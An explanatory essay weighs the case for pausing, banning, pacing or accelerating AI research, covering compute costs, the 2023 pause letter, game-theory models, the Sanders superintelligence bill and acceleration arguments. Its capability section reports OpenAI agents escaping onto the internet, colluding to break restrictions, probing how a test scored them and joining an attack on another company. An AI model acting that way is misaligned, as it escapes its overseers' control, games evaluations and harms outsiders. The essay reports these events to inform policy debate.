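# Should AI research be sped up or slowed down, and can it be slowed at all?

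## What would be slowed or sped up

Artificial intelligence (AI) research produces computer systems that do work that used to require human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. The people who build, study and regulate these systems disagree about how fast the research should proceed. Some want to stop it, at least temporarily, while others want to slow it, leave its pace alone, or speed it up as much as possible. Still others think the debate is pointless because nobody can keep research from growing wherever data and computing power are available.

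"AI" in this argument covers a series of activities, from a researcher's first idea to a product on the market. Slowing one of these activities can leave the others moving as fast as before.

### The inputs

Almost all of today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning. The developer sets up a network of simple processing units and feeds it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units when the network gets something wrong. The adjusted strengths, called weights or parameters, make up the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, building a leading system from scratch takes extensive data, specialised labour and a great deal of computing power, which together cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models.

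Computing power goes by the name of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, run or experiment on models. They count the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula that turns this count into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

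Their typical chip can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, achieves 15 to 35 percent of that in ordinary training, and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25 percent and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 11 million chip-hours, or 47 days on 10,000 chips, and costs about $22 million. That is well short of hundreds of millions, partly because it leaves out much of what a developer pays for before the run begins.

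Compute gets cheaper as chips improve, and researchers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with less compute or data (algorithmic progress). A limit on chips does not stop people from finding better ways to use the chips they already own. Methods and models also spread from the leading developers to those behind them (diffusion) through publications, rumour and the copying of a rival model's answers, so followers can skip many of the experiments that the leaders had to run.

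The researchers who find better methods are an input too, and AI has begun to do part of their job. Recursive self-improvement is the term for AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings on this in November 2026. METR found that the models of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that figure is about right, a company's in-house use of a model affects the pace of research as much as a large change in budget would.

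### From idea to release

Researchers first try out ideas for a model in experiments, many of them small. The training run then has two stages. Pre-training uses a huge general body of data, and post-training shapes the model's behaviour and improves particular skills. The company's own staff can use the finished model before anyone else. Public release comes last, either as a service on the company's computers or as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

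Rules on release are the easiest to picture because most people encounter AI only once it is released. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should have the legal power to block the deployment of models that pose a risk of catastrophic harm, with fines tied to the developer's worldwide revenue. Such a rule doesn't restrict research, so the developer can still use a blocked model to help build the next one. For open-weight models, release is also the last point at which a restraint can work, because nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them.

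A company can also keep a new model from its own staff. In 2026, Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Outsiders would hardly notice such a delay, but it may slow research more than a late product launch does.

A slowdown could also come earlier, at the training run. Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. A government could go further and cap the FLOP used in a training run. But a cap would not restrict small experiments, and most research and development spending on compute goes to work other than the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Their estimates are 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments,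 generating artificial training data, and models that were never released.

These figures cover only three companies, date from 2024 and 2025, and measure dollars instead of operations. They also don't show that a cap would affect only a tenth of progress. Experiments are useful largely because someone later applies the results at full scale, which a cap would prevent. However, the *International AI Safety Report* finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and bigger initial training runs. A cap on pre-training alone would miss much of the recent progress.

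Developers can also hold back at the research stage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on the capabilities of later models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental. The wait applies only to the new model, so human researchers and the older models that help them continue their work.

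### Pause, ban, pacing and the rest

Most proposals to slow down are meant to allow more time for alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. They differ in what they would restrain, who would do it, how long it would last and what would end it. The table also includes the view that there should be no restraint and the view that the order of inventions matters more than their speed.

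| Term | What it restrains | For how long | Who acts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Some defined kind of development, usually training runs above a compute threshold | A temporary halt, often months or a few years | Companies by choice, or governments | A date, or an event such as the opening of a regulator |
| Ban | A whole class of systems or research | No end date | Governments, and for a worldwide ban a treaty | Nothing, or proof that stated conditions hold |
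| Pacing | The growth of capabilities, while development goes on | As long as safety work lags behind | One company, several together, or states | Safety work that has caught up |
| Differential development | The order of arrival: protective technologies first, dangerous ones later | No fixed term | Funders, researchers, governments | The protective technology is ready |
| Accelerationism | Little or nothing; its supporters want AI to go as fast as it can | – | Developers and investors, with government out of the way | – |

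The categories in these rows can overlap. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". But his November proposals for a law, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, include blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. A company that reached such a threshold with its safety work unfinished would have to stop, so pacing as Amodei proposes it can include pauses, each with a condition for resuming.

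Differential development is compatible with nearly everything else in the table. Someone who wants defensive software and vaccines sooner can favour or oppose a pause on frontier training.

### A first sorting: the forum debate of 2023

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies for a six-month pause. That September Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the effective altruism movement's online forum about whether pausing was wise. In *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) reports that everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible, and whether it would help.

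They did roughly agree on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would forbid frontier models, for example any that took more training compute than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They would monitor the supply of high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that didn't join the pause. Work on smaller models could continue, perhaps overseen by a regulator.

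Alexander sorted the opinions into five kinds. One is the simple pause proposed in the letter, which would stop work for six months or some other fixed time and then let it resume. Thousands had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a simple pause. Alexander explains that companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, and that a short halt risks a compute overhang, in which unused compute builds up during the pause and allows a sudden advance once it ends.

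In a surgical pause, the leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most instructive models to study. They stop for slightly less time than their lead over less careful rivals, so if the nearest rival is two years behind, they can pause for almost two years. An anonymous researcher at a major AI company defended a plan like this, and Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, supplied some of the technical reasoning. In theory, a single company could carry it out. The plan's weak point, which Alexander concedes, is that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how long the lead is.

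David Manheim and Thomas Larsen wanted a regulatory pause. In Manheim's version, frontier development would wait until there was an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small models quickly and test new frontier models for signs of danger. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended a total stop. The argument for a total stop is that a sufficiently capable AI might fool a regulator or do harm during the test. Holly Elmore's essay on taking the case to the public started from a similar position.

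Nora Belrose argued against any pause. Matthew Barnett opposed most forms of pause, mainly because a temporary measure might become permanent, though he was willing to consider licensing. Quintin Pope doesn't fit the scheme, since he worried most about AI concentrating power in a few hands. Alexander ended up willing to try a regulatory or a surgical pause.

Elmore objected to this classification, telling Alexander that he had relied too much on opponents for his distinction between a "mere" pause and a regulatory one. She said that people who campaign for a pause mostly want a long one, during which alignment succeeds, good rules come into force, or at least nobody dies. Manheim similarly complained that many opponents were against something other than what supporters were proposing. The classification is still useful for asking every advocate what would end the restraint. It is less useful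 for deciding what to restrain, because the 2023 debaters mostly had large training runs in mind. By late 2026, the use of AI to do AI research had become a separate target.

### Three questions

People often answer one of three questions about a slower pace and treat the others as settled: whether it would be better than the present one, whether anyone could enforce it, and whether the companies and governments concerned would agree to it. In arguing against a pause, for example, Belrose predicts that the least careful researchers would move to laboratories in countries outside it, which bears on whether a pause would do good. Belrose also predicts that cheaper hardware would make the rules harder to enforce, but someone who wants a pause could accept that without changing their mind about its merits.

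*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) has a brief example of the same thing. It calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and building it safely is possible. The last two are reasons not to want a pause and have no bearing on whether one could work. The first bears on feasibility only if one adds that those states would refuse to stop or would cheat.

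Whether companies and countries would agree to a slowdown is also a separate question from whether one could be enforced. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the leading AI companies addressed agreement when they wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They also wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace deliberately, which is a problem of enforcement. The two questions are connected through verification, the means by which parties to a limit check that the others keep it. A government that can inspect its rival's data centres has less to fear from signing. The organic growth argument holds that AI research follows the supply of data and compute and that a general slowdown therefore can't be enforced, but this leaves open whether companies and countries would be willing to agree to one.

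Alexander points out that a country could negotiate a treaty and sign only if enough others did, so "China will never agree" is not an objection to starting talks. A firm yes to the first question also doesn't guarantee a yes to the third, even inside one company. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait.

Whether AI research should be sped up or slowed down also depends on who would slow down. If only the most careful developers stop, the less careful ones catch up, and that could be worse than no slowdown at all. A person can reasonably oppose a halt by only the careful developers and still support one that binds everyone.

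### The debate in dates

- April 2000: Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposes in the magazine *Wired* that humanity give up certain dangerous lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.
- 2002: The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the idea of differential technological development.
- 2022: "Effective accelerationism" takes shape as an online movement. In December the researcher Katja Grace publishes an essay urging people worried about AI to consider slowing it down.
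- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the open letter asking for a six-month pause.
- September 2023: The Effective Altruism Forum holds its debate.
- October 2025: The same institute publishes a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support.
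- 28 July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier* appears. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counts 1,134 signatures that day; the number later reaches 1,171.
- 12 September 2026: The four biggest AI companies endorse a slower pace within nine hours, by the account of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
- October 2026: Anthropic agrees to independent assessment of its models and safety practices by METR.
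- 30 November 2026: Amodei announces the delayed training run and the 14-day wait, and outlines a law to pace the frontier.

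## The case for slowing or stopping

The idea of giving up a dangerous line of research reached a wide audience in April 2000, when *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. The only realistic alternative Joy saw was "relinquishment", which meant no longer developing the technologies that were too dangerous. He had the atomic bomb in mind, and he hoped that engineers would stop their work, as the physicists of the Second World War had not.

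Joy traced his unease to a meeting in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who answered him in *Promise and Peril* (2000). Kurzweil thought these technologies were coming whatever anyone did, and he proposed ethical guidelines and oversight rather than relinquishment. A founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that worldwide relinquishment was "obviously unrealistic". Even if these replies are right that relinquishment would fail, they don't show that it would be bad if it worked.

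Two decades later, even people who feared AI rarely proposed slowing it down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that her colleagues were enthusiastic about the enormous task of building a safe superhuman AI but dismissed slowing research as too ambitious. By "slowing" she meant slower progress in general (for example, because funding fell), a shift from riskier work to safer work, or a halt to whole categories of work until researchers were confident that it was safe. She was unsure which of these measures would be wise, and mainly wanted people to stop dismissing all of them.

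The case for slowing down can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. More capable AI systems carry greater risks, up to the death or permanent disempowerment of humanity.
2. Protection against those risks takes time to build.
3. At the present speed, capability grows faster than protection.
4. People would use extra time well.
5. Therefore, AI development should slow down or stop.

### Capability and danger

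In July 2026, over 1,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) at OpenAI found a way onto the internet. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break OpenAI's restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cites the episode in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* as evidence that companies are losing control of their technology. METR investigated and concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the company's test was scoring them. That is less alarming than an attempt to escape, but about 700 of the agents still joined an attack on another company. Models from 2023 probably could not have done anything like this.

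Capability alone doesn't make a system dangerous, though. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *How to not build AGI* that the most acute risks come from systems that are highly capable, highly autonomous and very general at once. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A highly capable general system that can hardly act without a person is also easier to manage than one that can act alone. So the first premise is too broad, and slowing all AI would delay much harmless work. A narrower version of the premise still holds, because the leading companies are trying to build systems with all three properties.

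The size of the risk is a matter of opinion. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction. Nobody has a track record in forecasting extinction, so the figure is weak evidence of the actual risk. Grace uses it more modestly, to ask how confident any responsible person can be that AI is safe when the median researcher gives such an answer.

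Timnit Gebru, who studies the ethics of AI, and others objected that the 2023 letter played up a science-fiction scenario and distracted from problems AI was already causing. They may be right that the letter drew attention away, but the harms AI causes now don't make later harms less likely.

### Capability against protection

Protection takes time because alignment researchers have to try methods and find out which ones fail, and governments have to pass laws, hire people who understand the technology and write rules. Better AI could shorten the research, since a model that speeds up work on capabilities can speed up work on safety too. This is the most serious difficulty for the third premise. If both kinds of work went twice as fast, a slowdown would not help alignment research keep up with capabilities.

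METR's finding about Anthropic's faster progress concerns well-specified tasks, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports. There is no similar number for protection, and much of protection is not a well-specified task. Protection also depends partly on legislation, which faster models do not speed up.

The companies' own promises are perhaps better evidence that protection lags. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI said that in similar circumstances they would "stop development" and "halt further development" respectively. In September 2026 Sanders's office complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up these promises. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, but that is a small step compared with a doubled rate of progress.

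### What people would do with the time

Grace thinks that a delay of even a year or two could be worth a great effort. Safety research and policy work would continue during it. Relations between countries change often, so each year brings another chance to reach an agreement that isn't possible now. Public opinion can also shift quickly, as it did when the pandemic began in February 2020, and people who change their minds during a one-year delay may agree to a longer one. Grace notes that a year amounts to eight billion person-years, and people need to use only a tiny part of that time well.

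These are only possibilities, however, and a year can also bring a worse government or put a less careful company in the lead. Grace's view that a few years of random events would help on balance depends on the belief that the present course is bad. Someone who thinks things are going fairly well has less reason to want random events to change that course.

The first well-known attempt to gain such time was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and laboratories and outside experts were to spend it working together on safety. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for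 a Pause* (2023) explained that the request applied to a very small pool of projects, not to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market.

The signatories also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. But the signatories did not name anyone to decide whether a developer had met this standard. Training could resume when the six months ended, even if the standard had not been met.

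More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but no pause followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a six-month halt might have had little effect on the company. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company that year. On the letter's first anniversary, the Future of Life Institute wrote that companies had instead invested vast sums in infrastructure for ever-larger models. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

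The letter probably had more effect on politics. Observers credited it with making governments feel more urgency about AI, although GPT-4 had come out only a week earlier, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. AI company leaders also became more willing to talk about slowing down. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collected some of their remarks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same.

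### Would a pause in 2023 have been useless?

Some people who take the risks seriously think it was better that nobody paused. They argue, like defenders of a surgical pause, that careful developers can delay for only a limited time and should save that time for the most instructive models. The models of 2023, they say, did not much resemble the dangerous ones. Grace set out the core of this argument three months before the letter appeared. She found it plausible but "also plausibly wrong", and knew of no analysis that settled the question.

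One answer is that this reasoning covers only laboratory work. A government can set up an inspectorate, and two countries can negotiate, whether or not the current models are good objects of study. Another is that developers lose something by saving delay for later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, that restraint is easier now than it will be. Training a leading model still takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. In ten years, if chips and algorithms keep improving, a consumer laptop may be enough for meaningful AI development. Aguirre likewise expects limits on compute to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper.

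Events since 2023 support the objection on its narrow point, because researchers could not have learned from GPT-4 what they learned from a thousand agents sharing a message board. But the other uses of time look more valuable in hindsight. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that Congress had still done little to rein in the industry three and a half years after the letter. Six months would probably not have been enough to change that, but this is a better argument against the letter's time limit than against starting early.

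### From danger to delay

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that any one company or country should slow down, because a rival may build the dangerous system anyway. Grace examined this problem with simple two-player games in which each player chooses whether to build.

In her version of an arms race, a player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then considers two variants. In the first, if either player builds, everything is destroyed and each player loses ten units as a result. In the second, building leads to this destruction only half the time. The table shows one player's expected gain or loss.

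| Game | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Building always destroys everything | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Building destroys everything half the time | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Building is always the better choice in the arms race, but never when it means certain destruction. If the odds of destruction are even, each player does best by copying the other, because building yields −6 rather than −10 if the rival builds, and holding back yields 0 rather than −1 if the rival holds back. Two players who are both holding back then have no reason to start building, provided each can see what the other is doing.

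Under the same payoffs, if *p* is the probability that building destroys everything, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so a player whose rival holds back should also hold back once *p* exceeds 45 percent. That is far above the 5 to 10 percent in the survey of researchers. But Grace made these payoffs up, and she points out that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building. If the loss is 1,000 units instead of 10, the threshold falls to just under 1 percent.

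If a rival is already building, a player does better to build too as long as *p* is below 90 percent, however large the loss, because the rival's project creates the danger anyway. So in these games even a small risk of extinction can justify a mutual halt, but a halt by one side is justified only if extinction is nearly certain. This result depends on the assumption that a second project adds no danger of its own.

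In Grace's more detailed model, each player divides its effort between capabilities and safety instead of only choosing whether to build, and part of its safety work also protects the other player. In one example, the chance that an unaligned AI causes doom is only 7 percent, and the rival spends everything on capabilities. The player should still put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because half the benefit of its safety work carries over to the rival's system. With other plausible numbers, it should race. Grace concludes that it is far from obvious whether racing is wise, and the models don't support a stronger conclusion.

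The games also leave out the people who would die while waiting for the medicine that advanced AI might bring. Grace is sympathetic to this concern, but suspects that narrower AI, aimed at medicine, could deliver much of the benefit without the most dangerous systems. Others disagree with her. Advocates of slowing down need to answer this objection, since a small reduction in risk might not justify a long delay in something very good.

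### Pauses, bans and how they would end

When a pause ends, development resumes unless someone acts to extend it. Under a conditional ban, the people who want to go ahead must first show that the condition has been met. A proposal's name can be misleading about which kind it is. PauseAI, a campaign group that the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in May 2023, asks for a temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems. But it wants the pause to last at least until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. That could take decades, so the demand works much like a conditional ban. PauseAI also wants an international agency modelled on the one for atomic energy, which could judge whether the condition has been met.

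Yudkowsky thought the 2023 letter's proposal didn't go far enough, because aligning a superhuman AI might take decades and a failure could kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares call for a worldwide ban on research that leads toward smarter-than-human AI, and their institute has drafted a treaty for it. The ban would bind governments as well as companies. They reject the objection that this would give states too much power, arguing that states already ban chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. They want nobody to build the technology, "at least in anything like today's world". This wording allows for building it under different conditions, but it is too vague to determine when those conditions have been met.

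The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 proposes a ban on superintelligence that would end only if scientists reached a broad consensus that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and if the public strongly supported building it. Its signatories include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon. The statement does not specify who would declare a consensus, or whether researchers employed by AI companies would count towards it. Public support is easier to measure, but a poll, a vote in parliament and a referendum could give different results.

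A ban of this kind has to apply before anyone has built the system, when there is the least evidence about it. Aguirre accepts this, arguing that once a company has spent a fortune on a system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to leak or steal it. He says people can decide later whether to build a controllable AGI, but he wants them to do so with deep scientific understanding and after a worldwide discussion.

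The most developed attempt to turn these ideas into law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on 23 September 2026, and it has not become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

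In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition sets a low bar, since a system that only equals people at many tasks would qualify.

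The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A run of that size costs roughly $22 million by Denain and Wu's formula, so the pause would reach well beyond the few richest companies. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release.

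This is a clearer end point than the 2023 letter had, and the bill provides an expert board to advise the department. But a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving the department short of staff, or cut it short with weak rules. Sanders left the decision to Congress instead in the bill he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would halt the construction of AI data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports that only a later law expressly ending the moratorium could lift it, and Congress has found it hard to act on AI at all.

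Reason, a libertarian magazine, attacks the superintelligence bill for its list of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. The bill would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them, even inside a company. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so the magazine concludes that the bill would outlaw products people already use. It also objects that the criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

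The point about existing models is hard to avoid. Sanders and Casar would have the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they would rather alter some systems than destroy them. But a company can't easily remove a model's skill at AI research while keeping its skill at programming. Supporters who think that automated research is the main danger may not mind, but they would then be defending a ban on much of today's frontier AI, which is a bigger step than banning a system nobody has built.

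Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, Fortune reports, though it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Roll Call also reports objections, some from the industry, to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not one was reached.

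In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and might attract Republican votes. He wants to restrain such self-improvement until there is better control of the situation. A law would still have to specify how much control is enough and who decides.

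## The case for going faster

People who want AI to advance faster, or at least don't want it slowed down, tend to give several reasons at once, which usually fall into four separate arguments. Each combines factual claims with claims about what is good, so a person can accept one argument and reject the others.

| Argument | What has to be true | What one has to value |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs lives and wealth | Advanced AI will save lives and raise incomes, slower development postpones this, and extra speed doesn't add enough danger to cancel the gain | Lives lost through inaction count as much as lives lost through action |
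| People learn safety by building | Alignment research needs ever more capable models and would stall without them | Nothing that supporters of a pause reject |
| Markets and liability set a prudent speed | Buyers and courts make unsafe developers pay for the harm they cause, early enough to matter | Ordinary welfare, and for some people the freedom to trade |
| Growth and intelligence are good in themselves | Societies that restrain technology stagnate or fall under central control | More intelligence and more use of energy, in some versions whether or not humans benefit |

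### Lives and wealth lost to delay

The best-known version of this argument comes from Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, are "a form of murder". He expects AI to reduce deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value. The other 98 percent goes to everyone else, so the public would lose far more from a delay than the AI companies would.

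Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose a race but state the argument for speed more carefully. AGI that is aligned with human goals and used for good could cure diseases, counteract ageing and greatly increase economic growth. All else being equal, it is better to have these benefits sooner. But if hurrying makes AGI less likely to be aligned, it endangers the people faster AI would save. Whether a delay is justified then depends on how much it reduces that danger.

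The charge that slowing AI is murder assumes that failing to save someone is equivalent to killing them. Anyone who accepts that must also hold developers responsible for the deaths that a rushed system causes. So the principle doesn't favour speed by itself, and the answer depends on how many lives are at stake on each side.

Andreessen also overstates what a slowdown would take away. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* describes his argument as a straw man, since most people who worry about AI do like technology. A pause on frontier training would leave existing models in use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that a frontier company spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. A company that stopped capability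 research could keep serving its customers and give them some of the freed compute.

A pause would therefore hold back only the benefits that need later models. Those could still be very large. Today's models may be far weaker than the ones that would transform medicine, and nobody knows whether the narrower medical AI that Grace favours would be enough. But "any deceleration" is too strong, since delaying one company's training run by some weeks may cause no deaths. A halt of decades probably would, and the number would depend partly on whether new treatments are limited by AI or by clinical trials and hospital budgets.

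### Learning safety from capable systems

Some people who fear AI also want it to advance, because they think researchers can learn to control powerful systems only by working with them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for this view. The first is that researchers need powerful systems to study, since it is often hard to tell whether a result from a weak model will hold for a stronger one. The second is that capable models can do alignment research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to align more powerful systems. Google DeepMind has emphasised that future AI could help people oversee AI.

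Recent experience supports both reasons to some extent. Researchers saw a kind of failure in OpenAI's thousand cooperating agents that they could not have observed in GPT-4. As for models that do research, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment. But Claude still falls well short of them in choosing what to work on. Much of safety research is working out what might go wrong and how to test for it, so the supply of experienced people probably still limits the field.

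*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites Amodei's view that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. It also notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research buys. The evidence shows that frontier models help safety research, but not how much, or how soon researchers would run out of useful work to do with the models they have.

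That second gap matters because a halt would not take the existing models away. In the model of AI development in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a pause stops capability research while safety research continues. At full speed, a company in this model takes 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and spends 5 percent of its compute on safety along the way. If its total compute stays constant, the safety work adds up to

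0.05 × 18 = 0.9 months of the company's entire compute.

Suppose the company instead pauses for six months and moves the half it was spending on capabilities over to safety. The pause alone then provides

(0.50 + 0.05) × 6 = 3.3 months,

or more than three times as much. These shares are assumptions, and compute is of little use to safety researchers who lack ideas or staff. Still, a company that pauses can do much more safety work than before, if it chooses to.

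Racing, however, gives researchers less time to learn from each generation of models. If it doubles the speed of development, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose, each generation is at the frontier for half as long before a more dangerous one arrives. Better AI assistance could make up for this if it doubled the pace of safety work too. But fierce competition gives companies a reason to assign their staff and AI systems to capabilities instead. OpenAI promised its alignment team 20 percent of the compute it had secured, reportedly never delivered it, and disbanded the team in 2024.

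Racing also makes some safety research less useful. A test for dangerous abilities or hidden aims protects people only if someone can hold back a model that fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, call this ability "capability restraint". A company that can't stop without falling too far behind its competitors will release its model even after a test shows that it is dangerous.

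Supporters of speed can reply that staying at one level of capability for a long time also has drawbacks. Researchers may run out of things to learn from a given AI system, and people remain exposed to whatever dangers it already poses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* includes this exposure in its model, so slower research in that model harms safety in one way and helps it in another. This is a fair objection to an indefinite halt, but it doesn't support going as fast as possible, because researchers could also advance one step at a time and stop to study each new system.

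### Markets and liability

The argument from markets doesn't require anyone to know the right speed. Andreessen holds that sellers who disappoint their buyers either change or go out of business. He also relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that the people closest to a transaction have information no central planner can collect. The summary of *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023) says that the free market should decide the future of AI. Liability law extends the argument to people who aren't customers. If a developer must pay for the damage its product does, it has a reason to slow down whenever haste would cost more than it earns.

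This works only if the company bears the costs and receives the benefits in the right proportion. Suppose a product would bring society a benefit *B* and has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*. Society gains on average if *B* is greater than *pH*. By Nordhaus's figure, the company keeps about 0.02*B*. It can't pay more than its total assets, *W*, so it expects to gain if

0.02*B* > *p* × (the smaller of *H* and *W*).

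A company with assets of $1 trillion could pay in full for a possible harm of $10 billion, so it would go ahead only if the benefit to society was at least 50 times the expected harm, which is much too cautious. If the possible harm was $100 trillion, the company could pay only 1 percent of it, and it would go ahead even if the benefit was only a little over half the expected harm. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody could sue the company.

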